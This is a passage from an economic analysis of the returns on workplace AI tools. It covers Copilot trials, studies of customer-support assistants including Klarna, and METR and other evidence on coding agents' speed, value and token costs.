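Correcting for new tasks is more debatable because it assumes they have no value. When a tool makes work quicker, people sensibly do more of it. For example, a chart might take three hours by hand and one hour with Copilot. If a well-informed manager wouldn't have ordered it before but does now, it must be worth more than one hour of work and less than three. After subtracting the hour spent making it, the gain is between zero and two hours. The uncorrected method counts the full two hours, the upper limit of that range. The department's method counts a loss of one hour, which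 is worse than any outcome the manager would accept.

Transport economists face the same problem with journeys that people make only because a new road is faster. They usually value the time saved on such journeys at half the rate for existing ones. Under that rule, the chart would count as a gain of one hour.

This reasoning assumes that people choose tasks worth the time, but a trial gives them other reasons to do a task. Staff had a new tool to explore for three months, and their employer was paying for the hours. A picture added to a slide out of curiosity may be worth nothing to the department, and if so, recording a loss is right. But staff reported in the diary whether they would have done the task "this week" without a licence, so an analysis planned for the following month could count as new, and therefore worthless, even though Copilot saved time on it. For data analysis, the 1.7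 hours before the correction for new tasks is best read as a high estimate, and the corrected 0.6 hours as a low one.

### Microsoft's randomised experiment

The lack of a randomly assigned comparison group weakens the British evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade chose some licence holders at random, but it didn't measure the working time of similar staff who missed out.

Microsoft's researchers ran a randomised experiment with large firms in late 2023 and 2024, when Copilot licences were scarce. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Each firm distributed some of its licences at random within a group of suitable employees, and the researchers measured Copilot's effects from software records instead of surveys. Many workers, both with and without licences, could also use tools such as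 ChatGPT, so the experiment measured what Copilot added to the tools they already had.

Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. A Copilot licence reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours. The researchers estimated a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31 percent, for regular users by attributing the whole average saving to them, though they made up only a little over a third of those with licences. This estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. In a November 2025 revision, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of two hours a week for the 80 percent of workers who used the tool in the second half of the experiment. For a firm buying licences for everyone, the average per licence is the appropriate figure because it already includes people who rarely open the program.

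The result also depends on what counts as time spent on email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, measured only the time workers spent reading messages and found a saving of 12 minutes a week per licence. Time in Outlook also includes writing and sorting messages, but it can include pauses.

Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by ignoring people. Copilot had no significant effect on the total time they spent in meetings or the number of documents they completed. The researchers suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and few colleagues had Copilot. The early report did find that licence holders finished documents about half a day sooner, but this measured the time from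 start to finish rather than the hours spent working.

Nearly a quarter of the time saved in Outlook fell outside regular working hours. That saving is a private return to workers, who spend less of their evenings on email, and employers gain little from it directly. We don't know how workers used the rest of the time they saved. They had more uninterrupted time during the day, but the researchers couldn't see the content of their work, so they didn't measure its quality or value.

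### The minutes in Forrester's model

Saving 19 minutes a day over 220 working days comes to about 70 hours a year, or 5.8 hours a month, compared with the 9 hours a month Forrester (2025) assumed. If everything else in the model stays the same, including the 50 percent recapture rate, the present value of saved time falls from $18.8 million to $12.1 million. Total benefits fall to $30.1 million, while costs stay at $17.1 million. ROI drops from 116 percent to about 76 percent, and the payback period lengthens from 10 months to about 14.

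The other estimates can replace the 9 hours in the same way.

| Estimate of time saved | Minutes a day | Hours a month | Three-year ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 29 | 9.0 | 116% |
| Government Digital Service | 26 | 7.9 | 103% |
| Department for Work and Pensions, all controls | 19 | 5.8 | 76% |
| Microsoft experiment, time in Outlook | 15 | 4.7 | 63% |
| Department for Work and Pensions, no controls | 10 | 3.1 | 43% |
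| Microsoft experiment, reading email only | 2.4 | 0.7 | 14% |

The two rows from Microsoft's experiment include only savings from email, so they may be too low for the product as a whole. All six rows are based on the assumption that half of the saved time turns into useful work, which none of these studies measured. If none of it does, ROI is about 5 percent and payback takes about 31 months. Forrester also counted time saved when new employees learn their jobs faster, and without that benefit ROI is about minus 1 percent.

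Break-even estimates also assume that officials spend the saved time on more valuable work. Australia's Treasury calculated that a licence for a mid-level official could pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for "higher-value tasks", iTnews reported in *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. Nearly every estimate in the table is well above that threshold, but only if the assumption holds.

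Apart from saved time, most of the benefit in Forrester's model is profit from extra sales, which a government department doesn't have. Without that profit, a department with the same costs and number of users as Forrester's imaginary firm, where every user saved 19 minutes a day, would have an ROI of about 25 percent if half the saved time became useful work. If only a quarter did, the ROI would be about minus 28 percent.

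## Customer support: from more cases resolved to money saved

Officials in the British trials had to estimate how much time Copilot saved them, and nobody counted what they produced with it. Customer support is easier to measure because software records when each chat begins and ends, who answered it and often whether the problem was solved. An analyst can use these records to count cases per hour, but converting that count into money still requires assumptions about what the firm does with its staff and what its clients pay.

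### A study of 5,172 support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, some for subcontractors, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes.

The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025, but the company introduced its AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The assistant used an early GPT language model with extra training on past support chats, and it suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

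The company introduced the assistant in stages because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget for licences was limited. The researchers could therefore compare the change in agents' output after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it.

Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 cases an hour, 47 percent more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never had it. But the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting the assistant. After adjusting for the month, location, experience and each agent's usual performance, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant increased cases resolved per hour by 15 percent. A small pilot, in which the company chose agents at random to receive the assistant, gave similar results.

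Chats became 8.5 percent shorter, which by itself would let an agent handle about 9 percent more of them. Most of the remaining gain came from handling more chats at once. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more cases an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. New agents who used it performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied, possibly because these agents accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves.

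Among agents with less than six months' experience, the assistant was associated with a 40 percent fall in turnover. This could be valuable, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of agents leave each year and that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on output because managers may have given the assistant to agents they expected to stay.

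### Newer evidence from Alibaba

A larger experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a much smaller gain in speed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience, about half of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, or about five seconds.

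The fall in chat length at Alibaba was only 1.1 percent partly because agents used the AI's suggestions in just 29 percent of their chats on an average day. The researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have cut chat length by about 4 percent. There was also less room for improvement, because chats lasted under eight minutes, agents could already search a library of standard replies, and a chatbot had dealt with some customers first. The 1.1 percent is best compared with the earlier study's 8.5 percent fall in chat length, rather than its 15 percent gain, which also includes handling more chats at once.

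Customers gave slightly higher ratings when agents had the assistant, but were just as likely to return within three days with the same problem, which happened after about 38 percent of chats. A firm that counts every closed chat as output would count these customers twice. Among the best-rated fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back, apparently because using the assistant kept agents away from each chat for longer.

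Both studies tested assistants that advise a human agent and run on models that are now old. They provide little evidence about what current models can do, or about systems that answer customers without an agent.

### What is 15 percent worth to a firm with 1,000 agents?

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 agents, each costing $20,000 a year. Each agent resolves 2 cases an hour for 1,600 hours a year, so together they resolve 3.2 million cases at $6.25 each. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives a similar range of $2 to $10 for a call answered by a person. The firm buys an AI assistant for $1 million a year, and each agent's output rises by 15 percent, to 2.3 cases an hour.

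If the number of queries stays the same, the hours needed fall by:

1 − 1/1.15 = 13 percent

The fall is less than 15 percent because 870 agents, each producing 1.15 times as much as before, can do the work of 1,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a similar fall of 12 percent for the company they studied. The 130 jobs cost the firm $2.6 million a year, but its first-year savings depend on what happens next.

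| What happens in the first year | Benefit | Cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 agents leave immediately | $2.60m | $1.00m | 160% |
| The firm dismisses 130 agents with three months' pay | $2.60m | $1.65m | 58% |
| The firm stops replacing leavers, and 50 leave each month | $2.32m | $1.00m | 132% |
| The firm stops replacing leavers, and 100 leave over the year | $1.00m | $1.00m | 0% |
| Staff and sales stay the same | $0 | $1.00m | −100% |

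In the third row, departures at the industry's usual rate of 60 percent a year bring staff down to 870 in under three months. In the fourth, only 10 percent leave, and the firm barely recovers the cost of the assistant.

Even that result may be optimistic. A firm with low turnover has mostly experienced agents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no gain in cases resolved per hour for agents with more than a year in the job. The firms that wait longest for staff to leave may therefore also gain least from the assistant. If more new agents stay because of the assistant, staff numbers will fall more slowly, although the firm will spend less on recruitment and training.

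Some of the gain may also go to the agents. At the company studied, bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of their take-home pay, and managers thought the assistant might have increased those bonuses. Higher bonuses would reduce the firm's saving until it raised its performance targets.

The number of queries may not stay fixed either, because quicker answers could encourage customers who now avoid support to ask for help. For a firm supporting its own products, those extra queries would use up some of the saved hours without directly bringing in revenue.

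For an outsourcing company that sells support to other firms, the return depends on the contract. Suppose it charges $7 per case. If its clients have 15 percent more cases, the same 1,000 agents bring in another $3.36 million, an ROI of 236 percent on the assistant. If the number of cases is fixed and 130 agents leave immediately, the company gains $1.6 million after paying for the assistant. A client that knows this may ask for a lower price, especially if rival suppliers have the same technology. Cutting the price by 50 cents per case, or about 7 percent, would transfer the whole $1.6 million to clients.

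If the contract instead pays $14 for each hour of work, saving hours reduces revenue. The outsourcing company would save $2.6 million in wages, but its clients would pay it $2.9 million less in fees. The clients would benefit, and the company would be worse off even if the assistant were free.

The result also depends on the size of the productivity gain. If the assistant reduced the hours needed by only 1.1 percent, the fall in chat length at Alibaba, the firm would need 11 fewer agents and save $220,000 a year, far less than the assistant's price of $1 million.

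### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, uses an AI assistant that answers customers directly. A month after its launch, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the company's total. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents and estimated that the assistant would improve profit by $40 million that year.

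The figure of 700 agents looks plausible for that many chats. It implies that each agent would handle about 3,300 chats a month, or 20 an hour, which is demanding even for someone handling several at once. But the figure measures the work the assistant did, and Klarna would have needed 700 more agents only if all those customers had otherwise spoken to a person. The $40 million was a forecast made after one month, and works out at about $57,000 per agent.

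Klarna's accounts provide a rough check. Fintech Takes, a newsletter that examined the company's share prospectus, reports that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, the year before the assistant arrived, and by $37 million in 2024, the year it arrived. The second figure is close to Klarna's forecast, but the saving from the assistant depends on what costs would have been without it.

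| Assumed trend without the assistant | Expected cost in 2024 | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| Costs stay at the 2023 level | $240m | $37m |
| Costs fall by the same percentage as in 2023 | $201m | −$2m |
| Costs grow with customers' purchases | $274m | $71m |

The last row uses the 14 percent rise in the value of purchases through Klarna in 2024, which Banking Dive reports from the same prospectus. None of these assumptions is obviously right. Whatever reduced costs in 2023 may or may not have kept reducing them in 2024, and more purchases would probably have brought more queries. The cost line also includes operations other than support, and Klarna sold its checkout business in 2024, which may have removed some costs.

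In 2025 Klarna put more emphasis on human service. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said people would provide "VIP" service while AI answered easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna also tested having agents, some recruited from its customers, log in when demand is high. Customer Experience Dive quotes an analyst who said customers had received generic answers and that Klarna had laid off staff with valuable knowledge. Klarna maintained that customer satisfaction had not fallen.

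Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). If that is a yearly saving, it comes to about $70,000 per agent. If it is the total since the launch, it comes to about $34 million a year, less than Klarna originally forecast for 2024. Calculating an ROI would also require the costs of building and running the assistant and of the human service Klarna added later.

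Klarna (2026) gives larger figures for the whole company. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, revenue rose by 104 percent, operating expenses fell by 8 percent and the number of employees fell by 49 percent. Klarna attributes the change in its costs to AI in general, so these figures don't show how much the support assistant contributed.

Most of the fall in headcount could have come from not replacing people who left. Parameter, a financial news site, puts Klarna's natural staff turnover at up to 20 percent a year. A company that loses a fifth of its employees each year and hires nobody has 51 percent of them left after three years, which almost exactly matches Klarna's reduction. AI may have helped the remaining staff cope, but a hiring freeze would have reduced headcount with or without it.

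Outsourcing makes headcount even less reliable as a measure of the assistant's effect. If the assistant replaces agents employed by a supplier, Klarna pays the supplier less, but its own headcount stays the same. If Klarna moves work from its employees to a supplier, its headcount falls even though people still do the work.

More recent accounts show no clear further fall in costs. Klarna's *Annual report* gives its Swedish holding company's operating expenses before credit losses as 20.7 billion kronor in 2025, up 4 percent, mainly because of higher share-based pay and currency movements. Klarna's *Q2 Interim Report 2026* (2026) reports that the group earned $10 million in the first half of 2026, after losing $152 million a year earlier. The German news report *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $1.01 billion and a smaller loss than before. These results also reflect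 lending, credit losses and sales growth, so they can't confirm the $60 million saving.

### Employment in call centres

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer-service employment, including contact-centre jobs, to keep declining between 2024 and 2034, the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025) reports.

If every call centre gained 15 percent in productivity and the number of queries stayed the same, employment would fall by 13 percent. The fall would be smaller if many firms didn't adopt the technology, if productivity gains were lower, or if demand for support grew. Factors other than AI may contribute to any decline.

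Employment trends differ by country. In the Philippines, employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025 to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The economist Emma Harrington argues in Fortune (2026) that AI may have helped, because better language tools make it easier to serve customers abroad. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' written English, particularly in the Philippines.

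For a firm in a rich country, moving work abroad could save more than making its existing agents faster. If an American agent costs $50,000 a year and a Philippine agent $20,000, moving one job saves $30,000, while a 13 percent cut in the American agent's hours saves $6,500. A firm that used AI to make the move might credit AI with the full $30,000, although most of the saving comes from paying lower wages for the same work.

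## Coding agents: faster work, larger bills and uncertain value

Customers decide what support staff work on, so a firm that counts closed cases has a fair idea of what it gets for its money. Software developers have more say in what they work on, and some of their work is worth far more than the rest. Since 2025 many developers have used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, writes more, runs it and corrects errors, sometimes for hours. Large firms generally pay for agents by the amount of text they process, so a cost that used to be a fixed licence fee can now, in extreme cases, approach a developer's salary.

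### METR's two experiments

Some of the most careful evidence on time comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. For its first experiment, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers proposed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time. The measure was:

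Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with those in economics predicting a 39 percent cut and those in machine learning predicting 38 percent.

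An error of this kind would invalidate a business case. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. On a task that takes 10 hours without AI, the developers' estimate implies a saving of two hours, or $300. The measured result implies a loss of 1.9 hours, or $285, excluding the cost of the software.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little to their knowledge. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better tools could reverse the result even for these developers.

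In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools. The experiment included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first experiment.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

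Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data fit a substantial saving, no saving or a small loss. METR considers the results unreliable because developers were selective about taking part and about which tasks they submitted, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Many no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some who expected the most from it declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

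One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 19.2, a saving of 4 percent. If the developer had also submitted one of those 20-hour tasks, the total would have fallen from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47 percent. METR thinks this selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that its estimates are still probably a lower bound on the time saved.

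Other problems may push in the same direction. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to report how long a task had taken. METR did repeat its study, but the refusals make the estimates hard to use. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) wrongly reports that METR could not repeat the study at all.

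### Speed and value

Even perfect measurements of time would not fully capture a coding agent's value, because developers take on different work when an agent makes some tasks faster. For example, a hypothetical worker does 40 hours of core work a week, worth $2,000. AI doesn't speed up that work, but it makes data dashboards ten times faster to build, so the worker now spends four hours a week on them.

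| | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take by hand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 36 | 36 | $1,800 |
| Dashboards | 4 | 40 | $300 |
| Total | 40 | 76 | $2,100 |

The worker does 76 hours' worth of work in 40, so measured speed rises 1.9-fold. Value rises only 5 percent, from $2,000 to $2,100. An analyst who multiplied the 36 hours apparently saved by $50 would report a gain of $1,800 a week, 18 times the actual gain of $100. The dashboards are a sensible use of the worker's time, since they bring in $75 an hour against $50 for core work. But nobody would have made them by hand, because they would then have brought in only $7.50 an hour.

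METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) sets out the general rule, which economists have long used to measure the cost of living:

gain in speed on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain in speed on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones a person would do without AI, and new tasks are the ones they would choose with it. The imaginary worker gains no speed on the old tasks and 90 percent on the new tasks, and produces 5 percent more value. The rule assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce the most value. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

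The three measures move further apart as agents get faster. In METR's main example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day between documents and code, and AI doubles the speed of coding. The gain is 33 percent on old tasks, about 41 percent in value and 50 percent on new tasks. If AI instead cuts a five-hour coding task to one hour, the gains are 67, 124 and 200 percent, in the same order. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. These tasks resemble the charts and pictures that British officials made because they had Copilot, which the Department for Business and Trade counted as a loss.

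Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long engineers' AI-assisted code would have taken to write by hand. It similarly says these estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked three questions about value: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI an employer would need to replace them, and what fraction of their current value they could deliver if they lost the tools. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

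The choice of question greatly affects the estimated dollar gain. For someone whose work would be worth $150,000 a year without AI, a factor of 1.4 means an extra $60,000 and a factor of 2 means an extra $150,000. Using the speed figure as a measure of value would put the gain at $300,000.

Even the lowest of these figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. METR could see public results of the work of two of these respondents, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Respondents said they would give up a median of 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month, which suggests they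 found it valuable, although the choice was hypothetical.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Companies' own records don't rely on memory, but they record only code. Developers usually submit a set of changes as a "pull request", which colleagues check before merging it into the shared code. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers at Microsoft, their employer, who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They estimated how much these adopters would otherwise have produced from the output of engineers who never adopted either tool. Compared with that estimate, adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests over the following four months (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent).

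This gain came on top of the older AI tools that Microsoft's engineers already had, so it is more useful for a buying decision than a gain measured against no AI. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt the newer tools, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Murphy-Hill and colleagues leave open whether the extra output justifies its cost, because a merged pull request may be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

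Someone also has to check the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with use, and the company approached its target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, so there was no early sign of worse code. But an ROI calculation that compares pull requests with the AI bill omits the reviewers' hours and the risk from checks they no longer make.

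Much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers with public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code. The study matched each AI adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | Agents that work alongside the developer |
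|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Pull requests | | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A release is a version of a program that its makers package for people to use. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work such as reviewing and preparing a release, which AI has sped up much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human work at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. With equal weights on the two inputs, which is a simplification, the relationship looks like this:

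Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose code and human work both start at 1, and human work stays fixed. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. After the doubling, a firm would gain more by spending on reviewing and testing, because more code would add almost nothing.

Releases are also a poor measure of value. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. More have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the stores. Some may be very useful to a few people, and others may need more time to find users. The count also excludes software that firms write for themselves, and a small program with ten users can still save a firm a lot of money.

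Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That would be a very large gain, but much less than eightfold. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

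### Rising bills and falling prices

AI companies charge for agents by the token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent works in steps, and at each step it rereads its instructions and some of the firm's code. In an example from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking developers' output and AI spending, the first step costs $0.68 at the prices for Opus, an Anthropic model. The second step, which reuses stored text at a discount, costs $0.45. At $0.45 a step, a 100-step task would cost about $45. Among Jellyfish's customers, storing and rereading text accounts for about 83 percent of the bill, while writing code and other text accounts for 16 percent.

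According to the same vendor data, the median user's monthly cost at a typical company rose from about $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. The average across all users was higher, at $248, because a few people spent thousands. These firms chose to buy a tool for tracking such costs, so they may not be representative of other firms.

Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams by how much AI they used. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending was harder to justify without a direct link to useful features for customers. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, though employees can ask to exceed the limit, according to People Matters' *Uber imposes $1,500 monthly AI spending limit on employees amid rising costs*.

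The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates that someone who uses two tools could spend at most $36,000 a year under that limit, about 11 percent of the $330,000 median pay package of Uber's American software engineers. If an engineer's work is worth what Uber pays for it, AI would have to make that work about 11 percent more valuable to cover spending at the limit. A gain of 40 percent, the lowest median in METR's survey, would be worth $132,000, an ROI of 267 percent. A gain of 5 percent, like the imaginary dashboard maker's, would be worth $16,500, an ROI of minus 54 percent.

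For the industry newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely spoke to developers and managers at 15 other businesses and found two where spending had risen about tenfold in six months. Around half of the businesses had decided to let spending rise and start measuring the results, while others switched to cheaper models or set limits. One founder was not very worried about spending $2,000 a month for engineers who earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year. A gain that is small relative to those salaries would cover the bill, but the firm still has to find out whether it is getting that gain.

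Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, think the stories about Uber and similar firms are overblown. After talking to more than 50 corporate customers, they blame poor incentives and lax oversight at a few companies, and report monthly spending limits from $250 per employee to tens of thousands of dollars. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of AI spending to investors, but they do cite payment data showing that the median company spends $136 a year per employee on AI and the top 1 percent spend almost $90,000. Because costs vary so widely, an average ROI for coding agents would be of little use to a particular buyer.

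Fortune notes that bills have risen even though the price per unit of AI is falling. If a task that cost $10 last year costs $1 now, a firm that gives its agents 20 times as many such tasks pays twice as much. Many firms also move to the newest model and give it longer tasks, instead of buying last year's capability at this year's lower price.

The advertised price can also be misleading. Anthropic charged the same per token for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but the newer model divided text into more tokens. Jellyfish found that an identical workload cost 40 percent more, although users' weekly costs rose by only about 15 to 21 percent. Budgets should therefore be based on the cost of a completed task, with the number of tasks forecast separately.

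### Average and marginal returns

A firm that has already bought an agent needs to know the marginal return, which is what the next dollar of spending would bring. It can be negative even when the average return on all spending is positive. The following figures are for an imaginary developer over one month, with each extra pull request worth $200.

| Spending on tokens | Extra pull requests | Value | ROI |
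|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 | 8 | $1,600 | 1,500% |
| Next $900 | 2 | $400 | −56% |
| Total: $1,000 | 10 | $2,000 | 100% |

The firm doubles its money overall, but it would be $500 better off if the developer stopped after the first $100. Rewarding people for using tokens makes this overspending worse. The Next Web reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard after employees ran agents needlessly to raise their rank.

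Jellyfish, a vendor, found a similar pattern when it sorted 324 companies into five groups by tokens per user and compared their merged pull requests. Up to about 0.7 million tokens, companies got almost 11 pull requests per million tokens. Each further step up in usage added less than one pull request per million additional tokens, and at one step the total fell. But this compares different companies, and the heavy users may have harder work or larger projects, so a company that doubled its own spending might get a different result. Exploratory work that never becomes a pull request also counts as zero output.

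Jellyfish calculates ROI from the revenue and token cost of each pull request. It concludes that heavy spending on tokens starts to pay when a pull request brings in roughly $69, and pays comfortably at $100. Both figures are far below the cost of a pull request in developer salaries. Jellyfish puts a junior American developer's salary at about $12,500 a month, so one who merges 15 pull requests a month costs over $800 for each. Extra pull requests are probably worth much less than that, since developers tend to do the most important work first. If they were worth $800, nearly any firm should spend heavily on tokens. Jellyfish's cost per pull request is also too low because it leaves out review. Half an hour of checking by a colleague who costs $100 an hour adds $50.

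The larger difficulty is that few firms can say how much revenue a pull request brings in. Huang and colleagues report that one large American airline instead sets a token budget for each project as a share of the revenue it expects from the whole project. That revenue is a forecast, but managers can later compare it with what the project earned.

### What is a rewrite worth?

The 2026 rewrite of Bun, a free program that runs software written in JavaScript, looks like a strong case for coding agents because it took 11 days instead of an estimated year. Anthropic had bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted Rust because it automatically rejects many memory errors that had been causing crashes. Some copies of Claude wrote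 the code while others looked for faults, and Sumner supervised.

The tokens for the rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices, according to Willison (2026), though Anthropic's own staff don't pay for them. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to do the same work. If that means four people costing $250,000 each, the labour would have cost $1 million, and the ROI on the AI bill would be about 500 percent.

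That calculation assumes that Bun would otherwise have hired or assigned the four engineers, but Sumner makes clear that it wouldn't have. He called a year with no improvements for users "not a realistic option" and had planned to keep the Zig code and enforce stricter rules for writing it. Without AI there would have been no rewrite, so AI didn't save Bun the engineers' wages. Its value is how much more the Rust version is worth than the Zig version with stricter rules would have been.

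The cost of doing the work by hand is an upper limit on that value, as it was for the charts that officials made only because they had Copilot. For Bun, that cost includes a year of delayed repairs and features as well as wages, so the limit is higher than $1 million. The actual value could be far lower. To recover $165,000, the new version would have to save about eight months of one engineer's time over its life, or prevent crashes that would cost Anthropic as much. This seems achievable for a program that needed at least a dozen fixes for memory errors and similar faults in a single release. Other users would also gain from fewer crashes, but they pay nothing for Bun, so their gain is consumer surplus and would not appear in Anthropic's ROI.

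Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun in June 2026. It started 10 percent faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed", Sumner said. He was pleased, because the aim was to change the language without changing what the program does. Willison (2026) found that in mid-July the public could install the Rust version only as a test version. The rewrite was unusually easy to check because Bun already had an automatic test suite, with about a million checks that worked in either language. A firm without such tests would have to write them or accept more risk.

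The calculation would be different for a firm that had already decided to pay for a rewrite. Suppose a software company had planned to assign five engineers to the job for a year, at $250,000 each. Instead, one engineer using agents finishes it in three and a half months, with an AI bill of $120,000. Including that engineer's pay, the rewrite costs about $193,000. The company avoids $1.25 million in labour costs, so its ROI is about 550 percent.

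The avoided wages are a real saving if the company hires fewer engineers or gives its existing engineers other useful work, and getting the new software earlier is a further benefit. If the company would otherwise have kept the old software, the return depends on how much the new version reduces running and repair costs and increases sales.

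## Why surveys report that 5 percent or 74 percent of firms profit from AI

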